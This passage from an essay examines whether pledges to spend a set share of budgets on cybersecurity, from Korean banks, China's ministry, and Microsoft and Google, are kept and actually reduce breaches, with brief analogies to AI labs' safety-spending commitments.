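In June 2026, Sangwon Park, the head of Korea's Financial Security Institute, urged financial companies to spend 13 to 14 percent of their IT budgets on security. In The Asia Business Daily's *Security Investment Determines Financial Digital Competitiveness* (2026), Park put the current share at 6 to 7 percent, below the 10.2 percent in the industry's own report.

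One possible reason for the disagreement is that companies don't spend everything they budget. KB Kookmin Bank budgeted 86.1 billion won for security in 2026, or 9.9 percent of its IT budget, but expected to spend only 52 billion (김, 2026, *정보보호 예산 확대… '외양간' 고치는 시중은행들*). If the bank spent the rest of its IT budget in full, security would get about 6 percent of its IT spending. An AI lab could likewise reserve chips for safety research and then leave them idle.

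KB also had the largest security budget of the big banks, but only 17 of its 1,673 IT staff, or 1 percent, were security specialists. The old rule would have required about 84 security staff, though it may have counted people who are not among the 17. A company that promises only a share of spending can keep the promise by buying software that too few people know how to use.

### China's 10 percent target

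In July 2021, China's industry ministry published a draft plan under which telecoms and other key industries would put 10 percent of their IT investment into cybersecurity by 2023. The plan also aimed to expand China's cybersecurity industry to more than 250 billion yuan. The target was therefore partly a way to find customers for security companies. That is a reasonable aim for an industry ministry, but it gives little reason to think that 10 percent was the right share to spend on security.

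The ministry doesn't seem to have published a final version of the plan or the share that any industry reached, so we can't say whether the target was met. Because the target covered several industries, no single company was responsible for meeting it, and it could have been missed without anyone breaking a promise.

### The White House pledges of 2021

In August 2021, several technology companies made security pledges at a White House meeting with President Biden. Microsoft promised to spend $20 billion over five years to build security into its products and develop more advanced security tools. Google promised $10 billion over the same period, partly to protect the software that other companies build on.

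Both pledges were for fixed amounts, so they shrank relative to the companies as the companies grew. Microsoft's $4 billion a year was about 2.4 percent of its revenue in 2021 and 1.4 percent in 2025. It was still a large increase from the roughly $1 billion a year Microsoft had reportedly been spending.

The five years ended in August 2026, and neither company seems to have published a final account. Both could probably say they kept their pledges. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security. If each cost $200,000, they alone would cost $6.8 billion a year. Google bought the security company Mandiant for $5.4 billion in 2022, which would be more than half of its pledge if purchases count.

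Neither pledge made clear whether purchases or work on security products for sale would count. By early 2023, Microsoft's security business was already earning more than $20 billion a year, as much as the company had promised to spend over five years. Developing those products may well protect customers, but Microsoft would have had good commercial reasons to develop them without any pledge.

In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. A government review board concluded in 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft may have been spending all the money it had promised at the time, but outsiders couldn't tell, because neither pledge required regular proof of spending, unlike Boeing's promise of $455 million.

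### Whether companies that spend more have fewer breaches

Korea's five largest banks show why this question is hard to answer. The table combines the budgets and leaks reported in *올해 정보보호 예산 KB국민은행 가장 많아⋯신한은행 최하위* (이, 2026) with the 2027 plans reported by 김.

| Bank | Security's share of the 2026 IT budget | Security budget, 2026 (billion won) | Planned for 2027 (billion won) | Customers affected by leaks |
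|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 12.2% | 63.6 | 100.1 | 89 |
| NH Nonghyup | 10.5% | 80.1 | not given | not given |
| KB Kookmin | 9.9% | 86.1 | at least 100 | 119 |
| Woori | 9.9% | 61.6 | 76.3 | not given |
| Shinhan | 9.1% | 40.6 | 115.0 | about 25,000 |

The bank with the lowest share had by far the worst leak, and it had cut its security budget by 10 percent that year, which fits the idea that spending helps. But Shinhan's leak affected about 200 times as many customers as KB's, though its share was only 0.8 percentage points lower. Such a small difference in share can't plausibly explain such a large difference in harm, but luck or one badly protected system could.

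The 2027 plans give the opposite impression, because Shinhan nearly tripled its security budget after the attack. If its IT budget stays the same, security's share will rise to about 26 percent. A researcher comparing the banks' 2027 budgets with their recent leaks would find that the biggest spender had the worst record, and might conclude that security spending is useless.

Research on American organisations has run into this problem. Sen and Borle (2015), in *Estimating the Contextual Risk of Data Breach*, found that higher security investment was associated with a higher risk of breaches within a state or industry. The spending probably doesn't cause the breaches. Organisations at greater risk may spend more, as with Korea's building sites, and those with better security may notice attacks that others miss.

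A larger study, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), covered more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. It found that using more security technology didn't by itself reduce breaches. The technology worked better at hospitals that seemed to have made security part of their daily work than at those that seemed to have adopted it for show. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the researchers inferred which hospitals were which from traits such as size, age and ownership.

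Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that investments made before a breach were associated with fewer later failures than investments made in response to one. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. A safety share required by law may therefore help less than a voluntary one, though it may still be worth having.

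None of these studies tests whether a company that raises its security spending from, say, 7 to 10 percent of its IT budget has fewer or less costly breaches, so the evidence doesn't support any particular share or show that setting one is useless.

Korea's new rules could allow a better test, because the twice-yearly checks will apply only to companies with at least 2 trillion won in assets and 300 employees. Researchers could compare companies just above those limits with similar ones just below, before and after the checks begin. They would need to count breaches carefully, because more checks will also uncover more breaches. Counts of attacks would be even less reliable. The Asia Business Daily's *Card Companies' Hacking Responses Surge 1,554%... Budget Sees Only Modest Increase* (2025) reports that card companies' responses to hacking rose about sixteenfold over five years, which could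 reflect more attacks, better detection or both.

Companies can already measure some things that reflect their security more directly than a budget does. In the EU survey, 28 percent of organisations took more than three months to fix critical weaknesses in their software, and 30 percent hadn't tested their security in the past year. Customers would learn more from a promise to fix critical weaknesses within 30 days than from a promise to spend 9 percent of the IT budget on security. An AI lab could make a similar promise about the serious flaws that outside testers find in its models.
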